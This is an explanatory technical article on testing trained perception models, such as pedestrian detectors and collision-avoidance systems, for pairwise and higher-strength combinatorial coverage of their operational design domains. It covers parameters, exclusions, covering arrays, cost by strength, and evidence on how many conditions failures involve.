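# Testing a trained model on every pair of operational design domain conditions

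## Operational design domains and pairwise coverage

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system should work. For a car's pedestrian-detecting camera, it might consist of paved roads, speeds up to 60 km/h, daylight and street-lit night, and dry weather and moderate rain. Pairwise coverage measures how much of this domain a set of tests has reached. Testers list the domain's parameters, such as weather and time of day, and the tests have full pairwise coverage when every allowed pair of conditions, such as rain and night, occurs in at least one test. Software engineers developed the method in the 1980s and 1990s for ordinary programs. From about 2018, researchers applied it to trained models, which are programs that derive their behaviour from example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

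### The domain as a limit on the safety claim

The term ODD comes from automated driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), which sets out the six levels of driving automation, defines an ODD as the specific conditions under which a driving system, or one of its features, is designed to function. The limits can concern geography, roads, weather, traffic, speed or time. One example in the document is a system for use only on a military base, only under 25 mph or only in daylight. The 2014 version used the term "driving mode" more, meaning a type of operation such as merging onto an expressway, and the 2016 revision replaced it with ODD for many purposes. The June 2018 wording, which the British standards body BSI reproduces in its vocabulary *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), adds that an ODD may require certain traffic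 or road features to be present or absent.

The ODD defines the conditions under which a manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is safe. Under guidance from the University of York, the manufacturer shows that the vehicle operates safely within those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver. If the manufacturer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions, it may have to narrow them.

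Aviation has also adopted the ODD. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023) worked out how to define an ODD for aircraft products that contain trained models, starting from the data a model can encounter in operation rather than from driving scenarios. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues report in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" but leaves open how an applicant should demonstrate it.

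### Why an average is not enough

Developers usually judge a trained model by its average accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. The average weights each condition by its share of those examples. If one image in a hundred shows rain at night, a model that fails on every such image loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

The average also depends on the mix of the test data, even when the model stays the same. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. With Germany's actual ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

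According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named the first of these problems hidden stratification. A model with this problem does very well overall but fails consistently on a small group that matters. In a clear medical example from *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a classifier had an accuracy of 0.89 on men with a high body-mass index but found only about one in ten of the positive cases among them, though the uncertainty on that share is as large as the share itself. The accuracy stayed high because most of those patients were negative. The classifiers in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) averaged 76.3% but reached only 57.3% on their worst group.

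Testers also cannot safely guess which conditions are the hard ones. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), object detectors for driving that worked well on clear days found fewer objects in fog, became more selective in rain and did worst at night. The traffic-sign system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), however, had its lowest miss ratio at night, 0.17% against 0.67% by day. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different tasks and data. The second paper's explanation is partly that cars drove more slowly at night, which gave the system more frames of each sign. If so, the low miss ratio reflects darkness combined with low speed, and is weak evidence about performance in darkness at high speed. A test set in which two conditions always occur together cannot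 separate their effects, which is one reason to examine conditions in pairs.

### Basic terms and the smallest example

A *parameter* is one dimension of the ODD, such as weather. A *value* is one of a parameter's finitely many options, such as rain. Testers first divide a continuous quantity like speed into ranges, and each range is a value. A *test case* describes a situation by giving every parameter one value. A *sample* is one concrete input to the model, such as a photograph, that fits the test case. Thousands of different photographs can fit the same test case, and the model may get some of them right and others wrong. An *exclusion* is a rule that removes combinations of values that are impossible or outside the ODD.

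Take a camera that has to detect pedestrians, and describe its domain by three parameters with two values each: time of day (day or night), weather (dry or rain) and the pedestrian's clothing (light or dark). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. To count the pairs, multiply the numbers of values of two parameters, do the same for every other pair of parameters, and add up the products:

number of pairs = Σ vᵢ · vⱼ, over all parameters i < j

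where vᵢ is the number of values of parameter i. The formula holds when there are no exclusions. In the example it gives 2·2 + 2·2 + 2·2 = 12. Four test cases cover all twelve:

| Test case | Time and weather | Time and clothing | Weather and clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| day, dry, light | day + dry | day + light | dry + light |
| day, rain, dark | day + rain | day + dark | rain + dark |
| night, dry, dark | night + dry | night + dark | dry + dark |
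| night, rain, light | night + rain | night + light | rain + light |

Each test case contains three pairs, and no pair appears twice. Three test cases could contain at most nine pairs, so no smaller set can cover every pair.

*Pairwise coverage* is the fraction of allowed pairs that appear in a test set. Without the fourth test case, the set contains nine of the twelve pairs, so its coverage is 75%. Adding ten thousand more photographs of the first three situations would not change the coverage.

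Excluding a combination of conditions from the ODD reduces the coverage denominator, but it can increase the number of test cases needed. Suppose the ODD rules out rain at night. This leaves eleven pairs instead of twelve, yet the smallest test set grows from four cases to five. Night now occurs only in dry weather, so covering it with both kinds of clothing takes two dry night cases. Rain now occurs only by day, so it also takes two cases. None of these four includes a dry day, so a fifth case is needed to cover that pair.

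Coverage can also be measured for more than two parameters at a time. *t-way coverage* is the share of allowed combinations of values of t parameters that occur in a test set. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it the same way for machine learning. The number t is the *strength*, so pairwise coverage has strength 2. The four test cases above have a 3-way coverage of only 4/8, or 50%, and one of the combinations they miss is night, rain and dark clothing. When t equals the number of parameters, full coverage requires testing every allowed combination. Stefani and colleagues set that standard for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five parameters, but they call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour rather than a guarantee of it. Higher strength requires more test cases, often many more.

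A *covering array* of strength t is a table of test cases in which every allowed t-way combination occurs at least once. The table above is a covering array of strength 2. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) uses the term only for a table with the smallest possible number of test cases. The wider definition used here is more convenient because a tester often cannot tell whether a smaller table exists.

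### From compiler tests to image datasets

All-pairs testing began with software. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares*, Mandl (1985) describes tests for Ada compilers. One task was to check that a compiler ordered two values correctly. Four things could vary, each with four options: the left value, the right value, the comparison operator, and whether each of the two values was written as a literal or held in a variable. That makes 4⁴ = 256 combinations. Mandl used the Latin square, a layout from experimental design in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column. By overlaying two suitable squares, he obtained 16 test cases that contain all 96 pairs of options, each exactly once.

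This exact balance requires every parameter to have the same number of values, and some numbers are impossible. Mandl could not handle variables with six values, because no two 6 × 6 Latin squares are orthogonal. Later work dropped the balance requirement but still covered every combination. Czerwonka recounts in *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs* (2013) that Tatsumi at Fujitsu distinguished tables that contain all combinations equally often from tables that contain them at least once. The second kind is the covering array, which Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, treats as a generalisation of the first. The looser requirement is more useful for an ODD, where weather may have five values and time of day three.

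At the telecommunications research company Bellcore, Cohen, Dalal and colleagues (1997), in *The AETG System*, turned the idea into a tool that generated test cases automatically. Users could forbid combinations and supply existing test cases, called *seeds*, which the tool kept, adding only the tests needed to complete the coverage. The paper's introductory example is a telephone call with four parameters of three values each, which gives 81 combinations and 54 pairs. Nine tests chosen by the pairwise method cover all 54 pairs, while starting from a default call and changing one value at a time also takes nine tests but covers only 30. Testing so few combinations is justified by the observation that in many systems the troublesome faults come from interactions among a few parameters. That observation concerns conventional software and can't be extended to trained models without further evidence.

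Pairwise coverage was first applied to trained models about twenty years later. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed measuring datasets for automated driving by the pairs or triples of operating conditions they contain. With 20 conditions of three values each, a dataset would need 3,486,784,401 data points to show every combination, but there are only 1,710 pairs of values. Their measure also lets experts require several data points for a pair they consider important, instead of the usual one. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch then applied pairwise testing to images in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, both to plan new test sets and to find gaps in existing ones. Their model of a child crossing at an intersection has ten parameters and 9,216 allowed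 combinations, and 21 test cases cover its 321 allowed pairs. The method has also been used in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses two pairwise sets, of 25 and 13 scenarios, for the trained component of an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians.

Pairwise coverage of an ODD depends only on the test data and the description of the domain, so it stays the same when developers replace the network. Neuron coverage measures which internal units of a network the tests activate. Cheng and colleagues point out that nobody can prescribe what a single unit represents. High neuron coverage therefore does not show which operating conditions the tests included.

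Researchers disagree more fundamentally about what such a test set is for. Pairwise coverage ignores the *operating distribution*, which is how often each combination of values occurs in actual use, so a pair that occurs every day counts as much as one that occurs once a year. Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial selection for this reason. He argues that a trained model will always make some errors, so only statistics over representative cases can show whether it is good enough. Gladisch and colleagues instead want the test set to include every known and relevant effect, and they care more about individual tests than the aggregate result.

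Raw accuracy on a pairwise test set does not estimate accuracy on the road. In the four-case example, half of the test cases take place at night, whatever the share of night driving. A random sample of real traffic, however, can be representative and still contain no icy nights. Cohen and colleagues had already found that pairwise tests can differ from normal use. Two-thirds of the calls in their nine tests fail to go through, unlike in normal telephone traffic, and they suggested pairwise tests as a complement to tests that follow actual use. For aircraft collision avoidance, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) checks representativeness first and then completeness of the parameter combinations, because any data added to correct the distribution would change the combinations and invalidate an earlier completeness check.

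## Describing the domain by parameters, values and exclusions

A written ODD might allow urban roads by day and night, in any weather except heavy snow. Before a tool can count pairs in such a sentence, someone has to turn it into parameters, values and exclusions. For the crossing pedestrian mentioned above, Gladisch and colleagues arrived at ten parameters:

| Parameter | Number of values | Examples of values |
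|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 4 | morning, day, evening, night |
| Haze or fog | 2 | no, yes |
| Street condition | 5 | dry, wet, icy |
| Sky | 3 | cloudy, clear |
| Rain | 2 | no, yes |
| Reflection on the road | 2 | no, yes |
| Shadow on the road | 2 | no, yes |
| Type of person | 2 | adult, child |
| Pose | 3 | pedestrian, jogger, cyclist |
| Contrast with the background | 2 | low, high |

Multiplying the ten numbers gives 11,520 combinations. The formula for pairs gives 323, which can be checked by hand. The ten numbers add up to 27 and their squares add up to 83, so the number of pairs is (27² − 83)/2 = 323.

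Gladisch and colleagues then exclude wet and icy roads that do not reflect. This rules out two of the five street conditions whenever the road does not reflect, so it removes a fifth of all combinations and leaves 9,216. It removes only two pairs, wet with no reflection and icy with no reflection, and leaves 321 pairs.

### Choosing the parameters

Published taxonomies offer a starting list. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) specifies a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions for automated vehicles and a format for writing an ODD in those terms. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) lists the taxonomy's three top-level categories as scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) reproduces some of the more detailed entries below these, including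 junctions, road surfaces, wind and fog.

A taxonomy lists what can vary in the surroundings, but not which of these conditions a particular system can handle. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) argues that ISO 34503 and its British counterpart are misnamed because they classify the operational domain, not the ODD. It also notes that the relevant attributes depend on how detailed a model the system's operation requires. For example, the type of asphalt can matter because it affects how a vehicle handles.

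Testers therefore have to shorten the list, and which parameters they can drop depends on the sensor. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) condenses ISO 34503 to a few parameters so that engineers, regulators and journalists can compare driving systems. It keeps weather that affects sight or vehicle dynamics and drops wind and temperature. Those omissions would probably be acceptable for an ordinary camera, but omitting temperature would be a mistake for a thermal camera, which picks out warm bodies against a cooler background.

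Some parameters, such as reflection, shadow and contrast in the Bosch model, come from knowledge of what disturbs the sensor. A description of roads and weather is unlikely to suggest them. Gladisch and colleagues separate the *base context*, which covers the road network, buildings and vegetation, from the visual effects. Experts in driver assistance can then model the base context and experts in computer vision the visual effects, before a tool joins the parts. The vision experts can draw on existing lists of camera hazards, such as blur, occlusion and poor exposure.

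Hazard analysis works backwards from the harm. If the harm is a missed pedestrian, the analyst asks what could hide one and lists candidate parameters such as low contrast or glare from a wet road. Standards can also supply parameters. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a page where the US standards institute collects research on combinatorial testing, lists a 2021 method by Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez, who applied it to ODD elements from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a component malfunction.

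The list of parameters will probably be incomplete at first, and pairwise coverage cannot expose a failure whose cause is not on it. Gladisch and colleagues' larger model of roads and lanes had fifteen parameters and 6,604 pairs when they identified road friction as another factor, with the values very low, low, normal and high. Adding it quadrupled the number of combinations but added only 484 pairs, for a total of 7,088, because each of the four new values pairs with each of the 121 existing ones. All the earlier test cases were implicitly for normal friction, so the testers could keep them by entering that value.

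Stefani and colleagues suggest merging the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter, provided that a sensitivity analysis or a temporary finer split shows that this hides no safety-critical behaviour. The effect on pairwise coverage depends on whether the merged parameter keeps every distinction. Suppose the Bosch team merged rain and fog into one parameter with four values: neither, rain only, fog only and both. The number of pairs would fall from 323 to 319, but the requirement would become stricter. To pair "both" with an icy road, a test case must contain rain, fog and ice together, which is a triple in the original table. Merging in this way is therefore a simple means of requiring higher strength for two parameters that an expert suspects of acting together. If the team instead combined rain and fog into a single value, "poor visibility", a test with either one would cover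 that value, and the other could go untested.

### Splitting a parameter into values

Testers of conventional software justify their ranges by the *uniformity hypothesis*, the assumption that the test result is the same for every value in a range. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) illustrate it in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* with a car's braking system and the speed ranges 0–5, 5–30, 30–80 and 80–200 km/h. If the hypothesis holds, a test at 35 km/h gives the same result as one at 72 km/h, so testers need to run only one of them.

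A trained model may get some samples of a test case right and others wrong. A *cell* is the set of all samples that fit one test case. Wiesbrock and Großmann's version of the hypothesis is that every sample in a cell has the same probability of failure, rather than the same result. Testers should keep splitting cells until they expect this to be true.

An image-recognition network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same image, so probability here comes from which photograph the tester draws. A workable reading is that the cell contains no recognisable subgroup on which the model fails noticeably more often.

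Suppose a detector's miss rate varies within a single night-time cell. Some of the cell's photographs show pedestrians under a street lamp, and others show them in the dark between two lamps. In this invented example, the detector misses pedestrians in 2% of the lamp-lit photographs and 40% of the dark ones. A tester whose 100 photographs include 90 taken under lamps should expect about 6 misses, while one with an even split should expect 21, even though both covered the same cell and followed the same table. A tester who takes only one photograph, under a lamp, has a 98% chance of seeing the model pass and learns nothing about how it performs between lamps.

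The remedy is to split night into lit and unlit. In the Bosch model without its exclusion, time of day would then have five values. The number of combinations would grow from 11,520 to 14,400, and the number of pairs from 323 to 346, because the new value pairs with each of the 23 values of the other nine parameters. The lower limit on the number of test cases would also rise, from 4 × 5 = 20 to 5 × 5 = 25, because every time of day has to occur with every street condition. Splitting rain into light and heavy would add slightly more pairs, 25, but would leave the lower limit at 20. The two parameters with the most values set this limit, so a tester can usually make finer distinctions in the others without raising it.

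Sometimes using a different quantity works better than dividing the original one more finely. Stefani and colleagues mention translating times of day into ranges of illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface. Such ranges would have separated the lamp-lit pedestrian from the unlit one even if nobody had thought of street lamps. For continuous parameters, they base the width of the ranges on how critical the parameter is, since wide ranges can leave dangerous gaps and narrow ones increase the number of combinations.

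A tester cannot determine from any of this exactly where to stop dividing values. Wiesbrock and Großmann divide people's height into four ranges, one of them from 1.65 to 1.80 m, and ask whether a further cut at 1.72 m is appropriate. The hypothesis gives no way to decide this before testing. In his 2026 report, Wiesbrock concedes that such a refinement is hardly possible to define systematically with realistic resources, and he recommends modelling as finely as one can. This advice suits his method, which draws test cases according to their probability. In pairwise testing, however, every additional value adds pairs to cover, so the tester has to reserve finer splits for places where there is some reason to expect a difference, such as a physical effect on the sensor or failures that cluster within a cell.

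The hypothesis also applies only to complete test cases. An icy road at night is a pair of values, and 288 cells of the Bosch model contain it once the exclusion is applied. Even if every cell were uniform, the failure rates of those 288 cells could differ widely.

Two competent teams can produce different tables for the same system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that its specification process produced a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same airborne collision-avoidance use case. A coverage figure therefore means little without its table, since 95% coverage of a coarse table may represent less testing than 80% coverage of a fine one.

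### Stating the exclusions

A combination may be physically impossible, outside the ODD or merely rare. The exclusion rules for these three cases can look the same in a tool's input file, but they rest on different evidence, so it helps to record the reason beside each rule.

Claims of *physical impossibility* rest on facts about the world, such as that snow does not fall in hot weather. Gladisch and colleagues say they use the reflection rule only as an illustration. It would be doubtful in a real project, since a damp road under an overcast sky may show no visible reflection. If the rule is wrong, it removes 2,304 real combinations from the table, and coverage can still reach 100%. Forgetting to exclude an impossible pair is easier to notice, because nobody will be able to produce the picture.

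This asymmetry is a good reason to keep doubtful combinations. Stefani and colleagues remove a combination only if they can prove it is infeasible or non-critical, and equations of motion let them shrink the domain of an aircraft collision-avoidance system by roughly 60%. The "non-critical" criterion is harder to apply to cameras. Equations can show that two aircraft are moving apart, but nobody can calculate whether particular lighting will make a neural network fail, which is what the test is meant to find out.

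Rules can also exclude pairs that none of them mentions. Suppose the Bosch team added a second rule, that rain always leaves the road wet. This would exclude rain with each of the four other street conditions. Because a wet road always reflects, it would also exclude rain without reflection, although neither rule mentions that pair. The number of allowed pairs would drop from 321 to 316. Subtracting only the pairs named in the rules would give 317, and coverage could never reach 100% because one of those pairs is impossible.

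*Exclusion by the ODD* is a decision by the manufacturer. If the car must not drive on icy roads, the manufacturer removes the value icy. Applying this exclusion to the original Bosch model instead of the reflection rule happens to leave the same number of combinations, 9,216, but 301 pairs rather than 321. The 22 pairs removed from the original model are those of icy with every value of the other nine parameters. The number of combinations a rule removes is therefore a poor guide to the number of pairs it removes.

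Combinations outside the ODD still occur, unlike impossible ones. A road can freeze during a journey, and the vehicle then has to notice that it has left its domain. These out-of-domain combinations belong in a separate set of tests that check whether the vehicle notices.

An ODD that never mentions snow may leave unclear whether snow is excluded. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes for handling such omissions in OpenODD, a format for ODD descriptions from the industry association ASAM. The restrictive mode excludes anything the ODD does not specify, and the permissive mode includes it. Whoever writes the ODD can choose the mode for the whole ODD or for single attributes. Anyone who builds the table needs to know which mode applies, because under the permissive mode an unmentioned condition still belongs in the table.

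Rarity alone is the weakest reason to exclude a pair. Deleting pairs because they are rare gives up much of what pairwise coverage was chosen for. Stefani and colleagues allow testers to remove combinations with negligible probability only if the certification authority accepts this relaxation of completeness. The decision needs a risk argument that covers how often the whole fleet will meet the combination and what happens if the model fails. A combination that occurs in one of every 100,000 encounters with pedestrians will occur about 100 times a day in a fleet that has ten million such encounters a day.

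Small probabilities also add up. If a tester removes 2,000 of the 9,216 combinations and each has a probability of one in 100,000, together they make up 2% of operation. The estimates also usually come from recorded data, and a combination may be missing from the recordings because nobody drove at that hour. If a rare combination is dangerous, it is safer to keep it and, if necessary, produce it in simulation or on a test track.

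### Ontologies and probabilistic models

In a flat table, every test case has exactly one value for every parameter. This works for one pedestrian. With a second pedestrian who is sometimes absent, the table needs three more parameters for type, pose and contrast, each with the extra value "none", and rules that allow "none" only when all three have it. The Bosch model without its reflection rule would grow from 323 pairs to 612, and a third pedestrian would need the same additions.

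An *ontology* describes the domain by the kinds of things in it, their properties and the relations between them. It might record that a scene can contain any number of people, that each person has a height and a pose, and that a cyclist has a bicycle. Software can check such a description for contradictions and derive further facts from it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) splits an ODD into a taxonomy, which holds the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which holds the dependencies between them. One of the paper's examples is a car's smallest possible turning radius, which depends on its speed.

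Ontologies and tables can be used together. *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, by engineers from Bosch, Valeo and Stellantis, including Herrmann and Witt, uses an ontology to describe the environment in which a neural network has to work. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll et al., 2022) uses a single master ontology to produce descriptions of unusual traffic scenes, which software automatically converts into a format that a simulator can run. NIST also lists 2018 work by Klück and colleagues, who automatically convert ontologies into input models for combinatorial testing. The pairwise tool still receives parameters and values, so the conversion has to set whatever the ontology may leave open, such as the maximum number of pedestrians in a scene. That number is worth recording in the test documentation because it limits what the tests can contain.

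An ordinary exclusion rules out a combination entirely, but most dependencies only make a combination more or less likely. Fog, for example, is less likely at noon than in the morning, but it still occurs. Wiesbrock's 2026 model of an ODD represents such dependencies by attaching probabilities to an ontology. The modeller starts with the frequency of each value on its own, for example from weather statistics, and then adds the dependencies. A logical dependency sets the probability of a combination to zero, such as snow in warm weather. A functional dependency describes a tendency, such as temperature rising towards midday, with a setting for how loosely the data follow it. An algorithm then looks for a joint distribution that keeps the individual frequencies and fits the dependencies as closely as possible.

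No search is necessary in the smallest case. Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and warm 70%, and it snows 5% of the time. If temperature and snow were independent, warm snowy weather would have a probability of 3.5%. Setting that probability to zero means it snows only when it is cold, so cold with snow has a probability of 5%, cold without snow 25% and warm without snow 70%. With more values, many distributions can fit the same frequencies, and choosing one is a modelling assumption that someone should check against data.

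A model of the statistical dependencies between conditions does not shorten the list of required pairs. Stefani and colleagues note that these dependencies bring no direct benefit if a test set must cover every combination, however unlikely. The model can still help identify which missing combinations are common enough to collect first, and estimate how rare a combination is. Wiesbrock's experiments use probabilistic models for a different purpose, to estimate accuracy.

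The model may also need parameters that do not belong in the pairwise table. Wiesbrock adds season to his weather model because it explains why snow tends to coincide with a low sun. A camera does not record the season itself. Adding season, with four values, to the Bosch model would create 108 more pairs, and most of them would test only what sky, street condition and light already describe.

When even experts cannot state the dependencies in advance, which Christensen and colleagues consider likely for processes as complex as weather, the domain can be derived from recordings. Their method puts a bell-shaped function around each recorded condition, equal to 1 at that condition and falling towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the values αᵢ(x) of these functions combine into one degree of membership:

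α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded neighbours contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others contribute almost nothing, the result is 1 − 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if this number reaches a threshold, which the method sets using held-out recordings and a permitted rate of wrongful exclusion. Conditions known to lie outside the ODD must stay below a second limit, lower than the threshold, and the method narrows the functions that push them above it until they do.

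An operational design domain (ODD) derived from driving recordings can reveal dependencies that no expert wrote down, but it can also exclude conditions just because nobody recorded them. If nobody drove on icy nights, the derived ODD may leave them out, and the same recordings would then appear to cover it well. An exclusion derived this way is better treated as a proposal until someone finds out whether the missing combination is impossible, forbidden or just unrecorded.

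## Deciding whether pairs are enough

After writing down the parameters, values and exclusions, the tester has to choose a strength, from single values through pairs and triples to every allowed combination. The tester can estimate in advance how many test cases each option needs. The benefit of each option depends on how many conditions have to coincide before the model fails, which is much harder to find out for a trained model.

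### The cost of each strength

In the Bosch model of the crossing pedestrian, five test cases can cover all 27 parameter values because no parameter has more than five. Those five cases contain at most 210 of the 321 allowed pairs.

Covering every pair takes at least 5 × 4 = 20 cases, since every street condition has to occur with every time of day. Gladisch and colleagues obtained a set of 21 from the open-source tool PICT, at most one more than necessary. Similarly, for any strength t, multiplying the numbers of values of the t parameters that have the most values gives a lower limit. The lower limits in the table below follow from this rule, and the figures for combinations and test cases are Bosch's.

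| Strength | Combinations to cover | Lower limit on test cases | Test cases from PICT | Share of all 9,216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 20 | 21 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2,217 | 60 | 73 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 9,866 | 180 | 210 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 29,600 | 360 | 544 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 60,704 | 720 | 1,224 | 13% |
| 7 | 84,112 | 1,440 | 2,484 | 27% |
| 8 | 75,424 | 2,880 | 4,393 | 48% |

Moving from pairs to triples multiplies the set by 3.5, which in this small model adds only 52 cases. Even the run for strength 8 took 11 seconds, so computing time is not an obstacle. The expense is in producing and labelling the samples. At 100 photographs per test case, pairs need 2,100 photographs, triples 7,300 and all combinations 921,600.

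Adding parameters costs much less than raising the strength. For n parameters with v values each, the number of test cases grows roughly in proportion to

vᵗ · log n

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) gives an example with 20 parameters of five values each. Covering all triples takes 444 test cases, and covering all four-way combinations takes 3,019. With 30 parameters instead of 20, covering all four-way combinations takes 3,749 test cases, only 24% more.

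The logarithm is easiest to see with yes/no parameters. Full pairwise coverage of three such parameters takes four test cases, as in this reference's first example. Gladisch and colleagues needed 13 cases for 34 yes/no parameters, which have about 17 billion combinations. To cover every triple of 34 yes/no parameters, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) give a figure of 33 cases in a NIST guide also titled *Practical Combinatorial Testing*.

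When some parameters have many more values than others, adding another parameter may not increase the number of test cases. When Bosch added road friction to its model of roads and lanes, a set built from scratch still had 420 test cases. The parameters with many values already required that many, and the tool could vary the friction within them. A tester therefore saves few test cases, if any, by leaving out a parameter that has few values but might matter.

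### Pairwise sets and random selection

A team could also draw test cases at random, using a set large enough that it probably contains every pair. Gladisch and colleagues tried this on the pedestrian model, with 100 runs for each set size. Sets of 21 random cases missed about 28.5 pairs, covering roughly 91%. Sets of 50 missed about 3.2 pairs. Sets of 100 usually missed none but sometimes missed one or two.

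A short calculation explains these numbers. If all values of a parameter are equally likely, a random case contains a given pair with probability 1/(vᵢ · vⱼ), and n cases all miss it with probability (1 − 1/(vᵢ · vⱼ))ⁿ. Adding this up over all pairs gives

expected number of missed pairs = Σ vᵢ · vⱼ · (1 − 1/(vᵢ · vⱼ))ⁿ, over all parameters i < j

For the model without its exclusion, 21 random cases miss 29.7 pairs on average, 50 miss 3.2 and 100 miss 0.15, close to what Bosch measured. Most of the missed pairs belong to parameters with many values. For example, 21 random cases have a 34% chance of leaving out an icy road at night, but only a 0.2% chance of leaving out rain with fog.

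Random selection also needs many more cases to cover every combination of three or more parameter values. For ten parameters with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues covered all triples with 151 cases, while random selection needed about 914.

Bosch's random draws were meant to imitate untargeted driving, but they gave every value the same chance, and in real traffic some values are much rarer than others. If one in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians took place on an icy night, a team would need about 30,000 independent encounters for a 95% chance of recording at least one. The experiment therefore makes random collection look far better for rare conditions than it would be on the road.

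### Evidence from conventional software

Pairwise testing rests on the observation that most failures depend on only a few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined this observation by counting how many conditions had to hold for a failure to occur. In the paper's example, a microwave oven fails only when the power is set to high and the timer to 20 minutes, so the count is two.

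They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier data on medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 NIST guide adds network security software and a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures that need at most the stated number of conditions:

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
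|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance (planted faults) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in the table needed more than six conditions, but the share that pairs can reveal ranges from 53% to 97%. The lowest figure comes from an experiment in which researchers at Siemens planted realistic errors in 41 versions of the collision-avoidance module, for instance by replacing "greater than or equal to" with "greater than". Exposing all of these errors took tests up to strength 5.

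The percentages for real failures are less exact than they look. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. When a browser or server report did not make clear whether a condition was necessary, the researchers counted it, so some of the high counts may be too high. Error reports also include only failures that somebody has noticed, which biases the counts downward. A failure that needs seven rare conditions may not have happened yet. According to the NIST guide, as developers remove the easy failures, the remaining ones may involve more variables.

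Even the researchers who collected these data do not consider pairs sufficient for critical software. Their guide warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of a system's faults. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page on the same research, recommends covering four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance.

Practising testers have also criticised the method's reputation. *Pairwise Testing: A Best Practice That Isn't* (Bach and Schroeder, 2006) aims to correct what Bach calls unhelpful hype, although he counts combinatorial testing among his favourite things. A tester writing on DevelopSense, who considers their paper more nuanced than his own account, calls pairwise testing seductive because it offers a plausible story about one form of coverage in mathematical terms. He recalls a project on which he was planning tests when he should have been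 operating the product and watching what it did. The equivalent mistake for an ODD would be to spend months perfecting the table before testing the model on any difficult images.

Combination coverage can still be a useful measure. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared 295,624 test sets for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults. The projects were conventional programs, like the systems in the table.

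### Carrying the evidence over to a trained model

In a conventional program, a few parameters are plausibly enough to trigger a failure because a typical fault is in code that runs whenever a branching condition holds, such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300". The NIST guide reports that, of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, about 74% contain one variable, 94% at most two and 98% at most three. Failures tend to involve more variables than these conditions do, but the guide suggests that failures involving many variables could be rare partly because conditions with many variables are rare.

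An image-recognition network computes its answer from all the pixels together. Conditions such as rain or night affect it only through the image, and it has no branch that tests for them. The explanation based on branches therefore does not apply, and we cannot assume that the percentages hold for such a network.

Failures of a trained model could well involve more conditions than software failures do, because small disturbances can add up. Suppose a detector recognises a pedestrian with a margin of 10 points, and darkness, rain, fog, dark clothing and a busy background each reduce that margin by 3. The detector still works under any three of these conditions, which remove 9 points, but fails under any four, which remove 12. Tests that cover every triple could therefore miss this failure.

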